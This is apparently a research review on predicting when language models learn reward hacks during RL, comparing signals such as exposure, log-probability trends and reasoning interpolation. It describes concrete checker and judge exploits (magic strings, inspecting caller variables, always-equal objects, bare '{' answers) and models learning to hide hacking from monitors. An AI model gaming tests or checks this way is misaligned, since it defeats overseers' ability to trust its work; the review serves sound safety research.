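| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 24 | 51 | 150 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 26 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 0.06 | 29 | 87 | 420 |

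A constant push predicts the onset of "midnight" exactly but is much too early for the rarer words. The square-root law for large groups is closer for those, though its predictions are too late for "copper" and too early for "Tuesday", which had reached 47.7% at step 100. The plain gradient predicts onset far too late for every word. No single slope gives the right onset step for all the words. For example, a forecaster who had measured a gain of 0.22 per step on the common words would have expected "copper" to take over at step 26 instead of step 45.

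The rarest starting frequencies are also very uncertain. All of them are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared just once in 640 outputs. If so, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.87%, a range that includes the measured rates of "ocean" and "copper". Some of the delay may also have a cause other than rarity, since "Tuesday" required a different kind of story, while a copper key fits easily into a forest story. As "Tuesday" became more common, nine other words that the company tracked changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise for "iron".

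Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks take longer to emerge but are still a risk, and that no hack is too rare for training to find. The data fit the first claim but don't establish the second. Each step used 128 outputs, so even a word with a frequency of 0.16% would appear about once every five steps. None of these runs tests what happens to an exploit that the model never samples.

Other runs used the same prompts and hidden word, "silver", but scored the visible task differently. When an answer had to pass every check to earn anything, the visible reward stayed near zero and "silver" reached half of outputs in 38 steps. When the model could earn partial credit on seven checks and improve gradually, reaching half took 77 steps. It took 47 and 51 steps in two versions where the task was so easy that the visible reward was at its maximum from the start. Prime Intellect attributes this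 to competition between the two reward signals. When the task reward hardly differs between rollouts, the hidden word accounts for most of the difference in their scores.

When the system prompt told the 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colors, "silver" took off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64 without a system prompt. A 3B model showed the same effect, at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The instruction may have made "silver" more likely from the start, so these comparisons don't control for starting probability.

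The company also measured how much the hidden reward varied within groups. This variation peaked within two steps of the word's takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of outputs contained the word. This fits the formula √(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 50%, but a peak that late gives almost no lead time.

### Propensity times acceptance rate

An exploit may also fail to earn a reward. Lyu and colleagues studied language-model judges that sometimes accept a worthless answer to a math problem, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They asked which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first and whether they could predict this before training.

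Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs without further preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers, with 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them replaced by each pattern. They rotated these percentages across three seeds so that each pattern was used at every percentage. Because the policies had already learned the patterns, the experiments cover only what happens after discovery.

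Before each run they measured two quantities. Propensity is how often the policy produces a pattern, which they estimated from 4,000 samples. Acceptance rate is how often the judge accepts it, tested on 471 problems. The product is what they call exposure, which they multiply by the 256 rollouts in a step:

exposure = 256 × propensity × acceptance rate.

If a policy claims authority in 2.13% of its answers and the judge accepts the claim 61% of the time, the policy's exposure is 3.3 rewarded exploits per step.

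Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. Across the 14 cases in which a pattern took hold, the onset step had a rank correlation of −0.84 with exposure, −0.51 with propensity alone and −0.43 with acceptance rate alone. The log-probability of a reference exploit measures propensity at best, so it leaves out acceptance rate, which the timing of onset also depends on.

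For the first pattern in each run, the onset step was close to 280 divided by exposure. This is the 1/p₀ law with the acceptance rate included, and these groups of eight were in the range where GRPO should follow it. Lyu and colleagues also tried the kind of formula that a constant push would imply, which divides log(1/propensity) by the pattern's acceptance rate minus the average rate. Its rank correlation with the onset step was 0.73, weaker than the first formula's, but with only 14 cases the difference is not decisive.

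They then recorded predictions for new runs before training. In six runs, they taught the policy only two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either the lower propensity or the lower acceptance rate. The pattern with higher exposure won in all six runs and took hold within the predicted window. However, the windows were wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. For example, one pattern was predicted to take hold at step 82, with a window from 44 to 153, and did so at step 60. In all six runs, the winning pattern took hold earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

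In four further runs, they added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after finding a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take over in three of the four runs, and acceptance rate in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so producing the pattern gave almost no advantage. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original winner, another pattern took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

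Exposure counts rewards but doesn't measure how much each one changes the policy. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1−q)/(8q)). Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. All the exploitation happened on the hard problems, and even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 never took hold on the easy ones.

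Exposure at the start doesn't predict what follows the first takeover either. In one run, "{" took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86%. As the first pattern fills the groups, the average score approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still score above average. In all six runs with a later takeover, the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate.

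An appendix compares different measures of propensity, which matters for scoring reference exploits. For each measure, it reports how well exposure separates the patterns that took hold from those that did not, using the AUC, which is the chance that a pattern that took hold has a higher score than one that did not. The AUC was 0.974 with propensity measured by sampling and 0.976 with the total log-probability of the written-out patterns, so sampling was unnecessary. With the log-probability per token, the AUC fell to 0.543, little better than guessing, because that measure favors short, repetitive strings.

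This is good evidence that a summed log-probability can stand in for propensity under favorable conditions. The conditions were favorable because fine-tuning had taught the policy to repeat most of these patterns word for word, so a single text covered most of its class. The appendix also uses only the log-probability before training, not its trend. A pattern's exposure had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how much its share of rollouts grew early in a run, since the taught patterns tended to fade unless the judge accepted them. The early slope therefore provides different information from the starting exposure.

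In related work, Lyu and colleagues report that the model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affected when hacking emerged in CATCH, a coding test environment with planted loopholes. Wang and colleagues gave their judges a known bias, and linked differences in when hacking began across biases to how closely each bias is entangled with the task.

### The same starting policy, different dates

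Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate often doesn't mean an earlier onset when the rest of the training setup changes too, contrary to what Prime Intellect's account suggests. They recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems, with two sizes of Qwen3 and 33 training recipes that differed in learning rate, problem order, number of rollouts and other settings. Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach a hack rate of 50%. The same starting policy could also reach that rate at very different times under different recipes, and even repeated runs of one recipe varied.

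Their simulator, SimHack, predicts a distribution of onset dates instead of extrapolating one curve. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other outcomes. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, scores each rollout against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does, and adjusts the log-odds of each outcome. One part of the adjustment strengthens or weakens changes already under way, and the other adds new changes. Both parts let an exploit on one problem affect the probability of exploiting others, so the simulator can represent spillover as well as amplification.

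Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe, and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others. The average error was 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies by chance. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the study records the last step as the onset when that happens. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 13%.

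The forecast also needs a lot of data. To measure the starting probabilities, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million rollouts. That is roughly the number generated by 20 runs of their larger model at 256 rollouts per step, but the measurement can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same policy. The simulator's rules for how hacking spreads come from runs in which the researchers could already detect hacking.

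Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose among problem orders and found four that delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier, possibly because the end of training is then left with the hard problems, where honest solutions rarely compete with exploits.

More rollouts per problem also made hacking start earlier, whereas larger groups made takeoff less likely in the puzzle experiments. These results need not conflict, because Deng and colleagues increased the total number of rollouts, while Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a fixed number of attempts into fewer, larger groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a single success in a large group did not get the extra weight it gets under standard GRPO.

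A second loophole in the SimHack runs shows that choosing a reference exploit by its starting frequency can mean tracking the wrong one. The prompt showed a few example tests, and code that passed them earned full reward even if it failed the complete set. Before training, most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary incorrect attempts. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at that point, but they came to dominate during training.

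## What the direct test found

EleutherAI tested the proposal by comparing four early signals of which exploits a model would learn. One signal, the trend in the log-probability of example exploits, did no better than guessing. Another ranked every case correctly, but on a task much easier than forecasting a real reinforcement learning run.

### Why the test used supervised fine-tuning

EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning. Its earlier post, *Investigating reward hacking*, describes training Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding problems with exploitable checkers. The researchers varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem, but the models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs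 but passed because the checker ran too few tests.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in below 5%. EleutherAI chose GPT-OSS for its later work and planned to train it with reinforcement learning, but used supervised fine-tuning instead because of software problems, and because it allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve.

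Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on written examples, and each update directly raises the probability of their text. It uses no reward, and the model does not have to find its first exploit by chance, so the test leaves out the period when forecasting is hardest. In one respect, supervised fine-tuning should have helped the log-probability method, because the model was training on texts similar to the ones being scored.

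### The problems and the prediction

The problems come from djinn, a library that EleutherAI built for this purpose. It has about 1,200 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker. A program counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed checker and fails a secure one. Some checkers are trivial to exploit. One treats the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a passed test, and another skips all its tests if the code contains a certain comment. A checker that is harder to exploit keeps the right answers in its local variables, where a submitted program can find them by examining the functions that called it. Every problem includes a hint, disguised as something like a debugging log or a note on how the code will be evaluated.

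The researchers saved checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20b at log-spaced steps, close together early in training and further apart later. They used eight of these, the last at step 282. At each one they measured how often the model used an exploit without any help, sampling 64 answers per problem at the early checkpoints and 3 at the later ones. The task was to use only the first two or three checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would appear in more than 10% of answers at some point in training.

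The main analysis covers eight types of exploit. It excludes hard-coded answers and deliberately slow programs, because both can result from bad programming. In the model trained on exploits, six of the eight types passed 10%. A control model, fine-tuned on ordinary coding and math data, did not pass 10% on any type. That makes 6 positive cases and 10 negative ones, and only 2 of the negatives come from the model trained on exploits.

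EleutherAI describes parts of this design inconsistently. It describes two control models in one passage, the second trained on "misaligned" data, but only one in another. The total of 16 cases fits one control, since eight types times two models is 16, and a third model would make it 24. The checkpoint numbers in the results also differ slightly from those listed in the methods.

The conflict over training data matters more. Most of the write-up describes a model trained on one set of exploit types and tested on others, but according to the section on training settings, the model trained on the test set of 611 problems. The step counts fit the second description. At four examples per step, 282 steps would cover the 611 test problems 1.85 times or the 674 training problems 1.67 times, and EleutherAI reports 1.9. If the model did train on the test problems, the study forecast how quickly it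 would learn exploits it was being shown, which is easier than forecasting whether it would generalize to new ones.

### Reasoning interpolation

The most successful signal came from a method called reasoning interpolation. It assumes that a reasoning model will usually think about an exploit before writing it. To estimate how likely the model is to do this, a researcher needs reasoning that leads to exploits and that the model could plausibly have written itself. The method gets this reasoning from a modified copy of the model.

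1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. It still exploited in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
3. Keep the reasoning that led to successful exploits, and cut it down to its opening words.
4. Give the model under study the question and this opening, and let it finish the reasoning and the answer.
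5. Count the exploits, weighting each one by importance sampling to correct for the difference between the donor and the model under study.
6. Average over the problems, take the logarithm and repeat at the next checkpoint.

The donor's training examples contained no reasoning, so its reasoning style should stay close to the original model's even though its answers have changed.

The openings come only from attempts in which the donor exploited, so the weight should use the donor's probability of writing each opening given that it went on to exploit. As a shortcut, EleutherAI used the probability without that condition. On a subset of problems, the correction would have changed the result by a factor of at most about 1.3, which is negligible compared with the method's other errors.

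For comparison, the group took openings from two other sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a donor made from a different model, Qwen 3 8B. Sonnet received the question and a working exploit and wrote reasoning to connect them. The Qwen donor tended to mention the exploit only halfway through its reasoning or later, so the researchers started its openings at that point. This weakens the comparison, because text from the middle of an argument would look odd at the start of any model's reasoning.

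The table shows how the openings performed at the first checkpoint.

| Source of opening | Log-probability of 5 words | Exploit rate after 5 words | Exploit rate after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8 | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Donor from Qwen | −44.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Without an opening, the model exploited about 0.03% of the time. A five-word opening from its own donor made exploits more than a hundred times as common. The model assigned higher probability to Claude's five-word openings than to Qwen's, but Claude's rarely led to an exploit.

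### Slopes as predictors

For each exploit type and model, the researchers used the slope of each signal's trend line as the prediction, treating a steeper rise as a sign that the type was more likely to pass 10%. They also tried more elaborate curve fitting, which predicted no better. The second checkpoint came at about step 5 and the third at about step 12 to 14.

| Signal | AUC, first two checkpoints | AUC, first three checkpoints |
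|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Importance sampling, openings from Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Importance sampling, openings from Qwen donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Importance sampling, openings from own donor (reasoning interpolation) | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With 6 positive and 10 negative cases, each AUC is computed from 60 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of repetitions, even if all 16 cases were independent. The log-probability scores are therefore indistinguishable from chance, and so is Claude's 0.27. Log-probability could still be a moderately useful signal that scored poorly here by chance.

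The result is still poor because the task was easy. In 48 of the 60 pairs, the positive case comes from the model trained on exploits and the negative case from the control, so a signal could get all 48 right just by rising faster in the first model than in the second. The log-probability of the exploits did not do this reliably.

The same arithmetic makes reasoning interpolation's success less impressive. A signal that identified the exploit-trained model but carried no information about exploit types would get those 48 pairs right and, on average, half of the remaining 12. That is 54 out of 60, or an AUC of 0.90, which is what reasoning interpolation scored with two checkpoints.

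With three checkpoints, the method also ranked last the two of the eight exploit types that stayed below 10%. A random ordering would do this with a probability of 1 in 28. This is some evidence that the method can tell exploit types apart, but EleutherAI says that two such cases are too few for a confident conclusion. EleutherAI also tested only the 10% threshold, so it is unknown whether the score would still be perfect at 5% or 20%.

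### Why log-probability may have failed

The poor result has several possible causes, and the study tested only part of one. It scored each example exploit directly after the prompt, although GPT-OSS-20b normally reasons first. An exploit could have become much more likely after the model's usual reasoning while its probability directly after the prompt hardly changed.

The other three signals all included reasoning, but adding reasoning wasn't enough to improve the prediction. With openings from Claude, importance sampling did no better than log-probability, so the source of the reasoning mattered. These methods also let the model write its own exploit instead of scoring a fixed one, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Scoring the same example exploits after the donor's reasoning would help separate the two effects, but that experiment is missing.

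The wording of the exploits may also have been a problem, though this is conjecture. They were written in advance, and the model may have been learning to produce different versions. Summed log-probabilities worked well for Lyu and colleagues, whose policy had learned to repeat most of their exploit patterns word for word. This contrast fits the explanation but does not establish it, because the methods also differed. Lyu and colleagues combined the log-probability before training with the judge's acceptance rate, while EleutherAI used only the early slope of the log-probability.

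Another conjecture is that training the control model on ordinary code and math could have caused the same kind of early rise that Ren and Sutherland saw in texts their models never trained on. Suppose that in the first dozen steps an exploit's log-probability rises by 10 in the exploit-trained model and by 12 in the control, making the control look more dangerous. If the log-probability of a harmless program rises by 4 and 11 respectively, subtracting those rises leaves 6 and 1, which ranks the models correctly. EleutherAI does not report subtracting any such baseline. If this explanation is correct, the difference in training data made the task harder for log-probability, even though it made the task easy for reasoning interpolation.

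Differences in exploit length could also have added noise. If the researchers used total log-probabilities, a gain of 0.01 per token would raise the log-probability of a 300-token exploit by 3 and that of a 100-token exploit by 1. The longer exploit would have a steeper slope just because it has more tokens.

The checkpoints may also have come too early. At four examples per step, the model had seen about 20 examples by the second checkpoint and no more than 56 by the third. The log-probabilities might have become informative later, but the published comparison stops at the third checkpoint. However, reasoning interpolation did detect a signal using the same checkpoints.

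### Estimated and measured exploit rates

The group also hoped to use importance sampling to measure how often the model exploits when exploits are very rare. This could show that a planned training run is too short to find an exploit. The next table compares the estimates from reasoning interpolation with the rates from ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
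| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% | about 100,000 times too low |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 140% | 35% | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 110% | 44% | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 110% | 61% | 1.8 times too high |

The errors in the last column are calculated from the two rates. For checkpoints 6 and 25, EleutherAI reports errors ten times larger, which don't match its own figures. Either way, the early estimates are too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude.

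An error of that size would make a safety check worthless. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, the first estimate implies 0.0003 exploits, which would reassure a developer, whereas the measured rate implies 29. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on just two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but no plausible correction would close a 100,000-fold gap.

The later estimates are closer but not precise. Three of them exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability but can happen when a few of the weights are very large. The early estimates typically depended on one to ten successful exploits.

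The estimates also didn't rise steadily. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half, so a developer watching the estimate would have thought the danger was receding. A line through the first three estimates still slopes upward, because the first one was the lowest. These estimates are totals over all exploit types, and the individual curves used for prediction may have risen more steadily.

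Four of the more complicated types produced no exploits in ordinary sampling until checkpoint 25. EleutherAI notes that importance sampling did better on these, estimating a rate of 0.081% at that checkpoint against a measured 0.099%. But the comparison used 62 problems with 64 attempts each, so the measured rate is based on about four exploits. At the earlier checkpoints, finding none in nearly 4,000 attempts shows only that the rate was probably below 0.08%. The estimates for those checkpoints ranged from 2 in a trillion to 7 in 100,000, and the sample was too small to check any of them.

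### Accidental and deliberate exploits

To find out why the early estimates were so low, the researchers searched the model's reasoning before each of its own exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such words | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
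| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that the checker wrongly accepted. Deliberate exploits became the majority only later. The donor's openings already mention exploiting, so they don't match the reasoning that led to most of the early exploits.

The figure for checkpoint 6 is weak evidence because it represents only three exploits out of four. The change between checkpoints 15 and 44 is much better supported. If the exploits examined are typical, combining these shares with the measured rates gives a rough estimate of how common each kind was. Exploits without such words rose from about 0.28% of answers to 1.1%, while exploits with them, the deliberate kind, rose from 0.17% to 5.5% and accounted for most of the growth. This would explain how reasoning interpolation could badly underestimate the early rate and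 still predict which types would increase sharply.

But searching for words is a crude test of intent, because a model can plan to import a module that contains the answers without calling it cheating. And if a hint looks like part of the specification, a model that follows it into an exploit may be trying to follow instructions. EleutherAI also doesn't say whether these counts include hard-coded answers and slow programs, the two types it left out of its main analyses because they often come from poor code. If they do, some of the early accidents may just be bad programs.

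Beigi and colleagues found a related change during actual reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws, and examined its reasoning about a fixed set of hacks at successive checkpoints. The model's reasoning treated 82% of the hacks as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14% by step 200. Over the same period, the share of cases in which it described the program as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. One hack returns an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. Early in training, the model's reasoning described this as a way to make the output match the target. By step 140, it described the program as sorting nothing but still passing the tests.

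The parallel is only partial. In that example, the model wrote the early hacks on purpose and seems to have mistaken them for valid solutions, whereas the accidents in the fine-tuning study may not have involved the checker at all. Beigi and colleagues also give a reason to distrust word searches. When they asked the model directly how a program could pass without solving the task, about a third of the times it recognized the trick, its written reasoning had not mentioned it.

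Models also differ in how openly they reason about cheating. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that became very prone to hacking through reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking, and Kimi did not. Openings that announce an exploit would therefore suit GPT-OSS far better than Kimi, and EleutherAI tested reasoning interpolation only on GPT-OSS.

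### The nearest tests in reinforcement learning

No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison in reinforcement learning. The code repository for EleutherAI's *Leading Indicators of Reward Hacking* includes scripts for GRPO training and for analyzing when models start to hack, so the group evidently had such a test in mind. The test would need some models that hack and others that don't, despite training on the same kind of data. The GPT-OSS results above suggest that getting such a model to hack is less of an obstacle than it was. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also aims to provide open-source support for studying models that learn to hack this way.

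Beigi and colleagues came closest to a positive result, using a different signal. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that exploited the flawed tests. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it and what flaw it might be using. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score was the share of programs for which all three grades were at least 4. Like the log-probability of a reference exploit, this score depends on exploits that someone has already written, but it measures whether the model understands them rather than how likely it is to write them.

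The score reached 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began at about step 164. The researchers chose 0.35 afterwards to describe the curve, so the lead time might be shorter with a threshold fixed in advance. Better evidence comes from checkpoints where the current hack rate was below 5%. Twenty steps later, the hack rate averaged 5% for checkpoints with low warning scores, 18% for medium scores and 37% for high scores. The score therefore contained information that counting exploits would have missed. All 200 checkpoints in this analysis came from before the onset of hacking, which suggests that every run in it eventually hacked. If so, the analysis can't measure how often the score would raise a false alarm in runs that never hacked.

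Another experiment shows how such a false alarm could happen. At about step 180, with the hack rate at 40%, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. The hack rate fell to 3%, but the warning score stayed at about 0.73, so anyone using it to predict hacking under the new tests would have been wrong. The score did reflect something real, because a model can still know an exploit when it has no current tendency to use it. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164.

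Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs that provide much of what a proper test of log-probability would need, because hacking begins at widely varying times on the same set of problems. They plan to release the rollouts, rewards and detected hacks from each step, but scoring a reference exploit would also require the models' weights at successive checkpoints, which their description of the dataset doesn't mention. Their simulator, which doesn't use log-probability trends, ranked training recipes by onset with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for a ranking based on five real runs of each recipe.

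A much smaller test would be enough to start with. The planted-word runs at Prime Intellect cost as little as 64 cents and took about half an hour. The exploit is a single word, so the reference text would match it exactly, and no reasoning comes before it. The company found that above a starting frequency of about 1%, each doubling made the word take over three to five steps sooner. Below 1%, the starting frequency predicts the timing poorly. Scoring the word's log-probability at each step would show whether its early trend predicts the timing better.

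## Why the exploit must be known beforehand

The planted-word test would be simple because the researchers choose the exploit. In ordinary training nobody chooses the exploit, so a developer can only score exploits that someone has already seen or thought of.

### Ten flat curves

A researcher must have the text of an exploit to compute its log-probability. Counting exploits doesn't require the text beforehand, because a good detector can flag an exploit that nobody has described. When Wong and colleagues ran each LeetCode program against the real tests, wrong programs failed no matter how they had passed the checker. But a detector finds nothing until the policy samples an exploit, so counting gives no warning before then. Counting also fails if the detector has the same flaw as the checker, which is why Deng and colleagues limit their forecasts to detectable hacking. Their simulator sorts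 rollouts into correct, hacking and other, so it would misclassify any exploit that their detectors missed.

If every exploit belongs to exactly one kind, the chance that a rollout is an exploit is

P(any exploit) = P(listed kinds) + P(unlisted kinds).

Scoring reference exploits gives a lower bound on the probability of the known kinds of exploit, since each reference text is only one wording of its kind. It doesn't measure the probability of unknown kinds, which may be much larger.

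Suppose a researcher tracks ten exploits, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and only one possible wording. An eleventh exploit, which the researcher does not track, has a probability of 1 in 10,000, equal to the other ten combined. Each training step raises the eleventh exploit's log-odds by 0.1 and lowers the probability of every other output by the same factor.

| Step | Log-probability of each listed exploit | Probability of the unlisted exploit | Expected unlisted exploits in 256 rollouts |
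|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.5 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 40 | −11.5 | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| 80 | −11.8 | 23% | 59 |
| 120 | −14.4 | 94% | 241 |

The ten listed exploits made up half the total risk at the start, but their curves have hardly moved by step 80, when nearly a quarter of rollouts are exploits. The curves then fall because the unlisted exploit takes probability away from everything else. Someone watching only these curves would conclude that the run was becoming safer.

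EleutherAI acknowledges this problem. Even a precise hack rate for one class of exploits, it notes, could overlook other hacks with higher probability.

Some rewarded errors are hard to list. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short Python tasks with about three tests each, then checked the rewarded programs against a different set of about 105 tests per task. In the main model's runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger set. Zhang judged nearly half of these to be wrong, and either attributed the rest to problems with the tests or could not settle them. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts and contained no trick. The 55 programs in the largest group were all different, so no single reference text could have represented them.

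### The hindsight trap

After a run has ended in hacking, a researcher can write down the winning exploit and score it at the saved checkpoints. The curve will probably seem to contain an early warning, because the researcher chose an exploit whose probability had risen. An exploit that went from 1 in 100,000 rollouts to half of all rollouts gained 10.8 in log-probability, so its curve must have risen at some point.

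Chance alone can produce a convincing curve. Suppose that 1,000 possible exploits each move up or down by 1 in log-probability between checkpoints, with equal chances. After five moves, about 31 of them will have risen every time. After ten, about one will have. Its curve is a straight line, and someone who sees only this curve may think that the first half predicted the second. But the other 30 had the same first half, and each later move was still equally likely to be up or down.

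Researchers who try to predict sudden collapses in ecosystems and other systems have faced the same problem. Testing a warning signal on past collapses measures how often a warning came before a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows a warning. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) compares confusing the two to an error in a California criminal case. The prosecution argued that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match the culprit's description. The lower courts treated this as proof that the matching defendant was guilty, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision.

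A warning signal can precede every abrupt change and still often appear when no change follows. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of financial markets, found that variability rose before every known crash, but it also found seven strong rises that no crash followed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the standard warning signals even though they never change abruptly. Log-probabilities may also give false warnings early in training, when Ren and Sutherland saw many unrelated texts become more likely for a while.

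A fair test requires choosing the exploits, the trend to look for and the alarm threshold before the run. Afterwards, the researcher reports every log-probability curve, including those from runs that never hacked, and counts false alarms across all runs. If an unlisted exploit takes over without an alarm, the run counts as a miss.

Suppose a group tracks the log-probability of 20 exploits in each of 50 runs, which gives 1,000 curves. Ten runs end in hacking by a listed exploit, and the curve for that exploit gives an alarm in all ten. If 10% of the other 990 curves also give an alarm, there are 109 alarms in total and only 9% of them are right. If the curves are independent, a run without hacking has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 5% would require a threshold that only about one harmless curve in 390 crosses. Real curves tend to move together, so the threshold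 could be somewhat lower, but a longer list of exploits still needs a stricter threshold.

A developer can also estimate the coverage of a fixed list. If the list already contained the winning exploit in eight of ten past runs, the best estimate is that it covers 80% of similar cases. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from 44% to 97%, and the estimate might not apply to a new model or a new kind of task.

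Zhang's study is a good model for this kind of test. Zhang registered the main predictions before training and labeled every result confirmatory or exploratory. The design was then repeated on two more model families, under a plan that Zhang had fixed before any data from them existed.

### Why not fix the flaw?

A developer who knows an exploit well enough to write it down could remove the flaw it relies on. In the LeetCode environment, this would be the right response. If the checker ran the tests in a separate program that the submitted code could not change, redefining the test function would have no effect and no forecast would be needed.

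Large developers can't always fix flaws that quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all its training environments, with humans judging the cases it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and misconfigurations "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the pause it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after repairs. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

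This is strong evidence that known flaws can go unfixed for a time, but weaker evidence for tracking log-probabilities, because a developer can take a flagged environment out of training until someone fixes it, as Anthropic did. Developers could still use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. A flaw is more urgent when its exploit is already fairly likely and the checker nearly always rewards it than when the policy would almost never find it.

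Other flaws have no simple fix. When the reward comes from a trained model, no single line of code contains the mistake. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called the Hacker to find exploits in a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences). They then retrained the reward model on those exploits and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. Llama still cheated on 32.3% of coding tasks, compared with 56.9% under the original reward model and 3.8% before reinforcement learning.

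Developers could instead penalize known exploits during training, using a monitor that detects them. Deng and colleagues warn that this can teach the policy to hide its hacking from the monitor.

Fixing one environment also doesn't fix others with a similar flaw. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. The log-probability of a reference text containing such a note could show whether the habit was spreading to tasks where nobody had seen it yet.

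In the coding experiments with three known flaws, Beigi and colleagues tested the effect of fixing only some of them. They took a model already hacking in about 40% of rollouts and removed two of the three flaws. Sixty steps later, exploits of the remaining flaw made up 49% to 61% of rollouts, depending on which flaw was left, and 85% to 91% of all hacks. The other hacks may have come from imperfect fixes or from exploits outside the three known flaws.

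### A known exploit as a gauge

The log-probability of a known exploit might also be worth tracking after the exploit is fixed, as a measure of the policy's general tendency to cheat. If learning one exploit makes others more likely, a rise in this log-probability could be a sign of exploits that nobody has listed.

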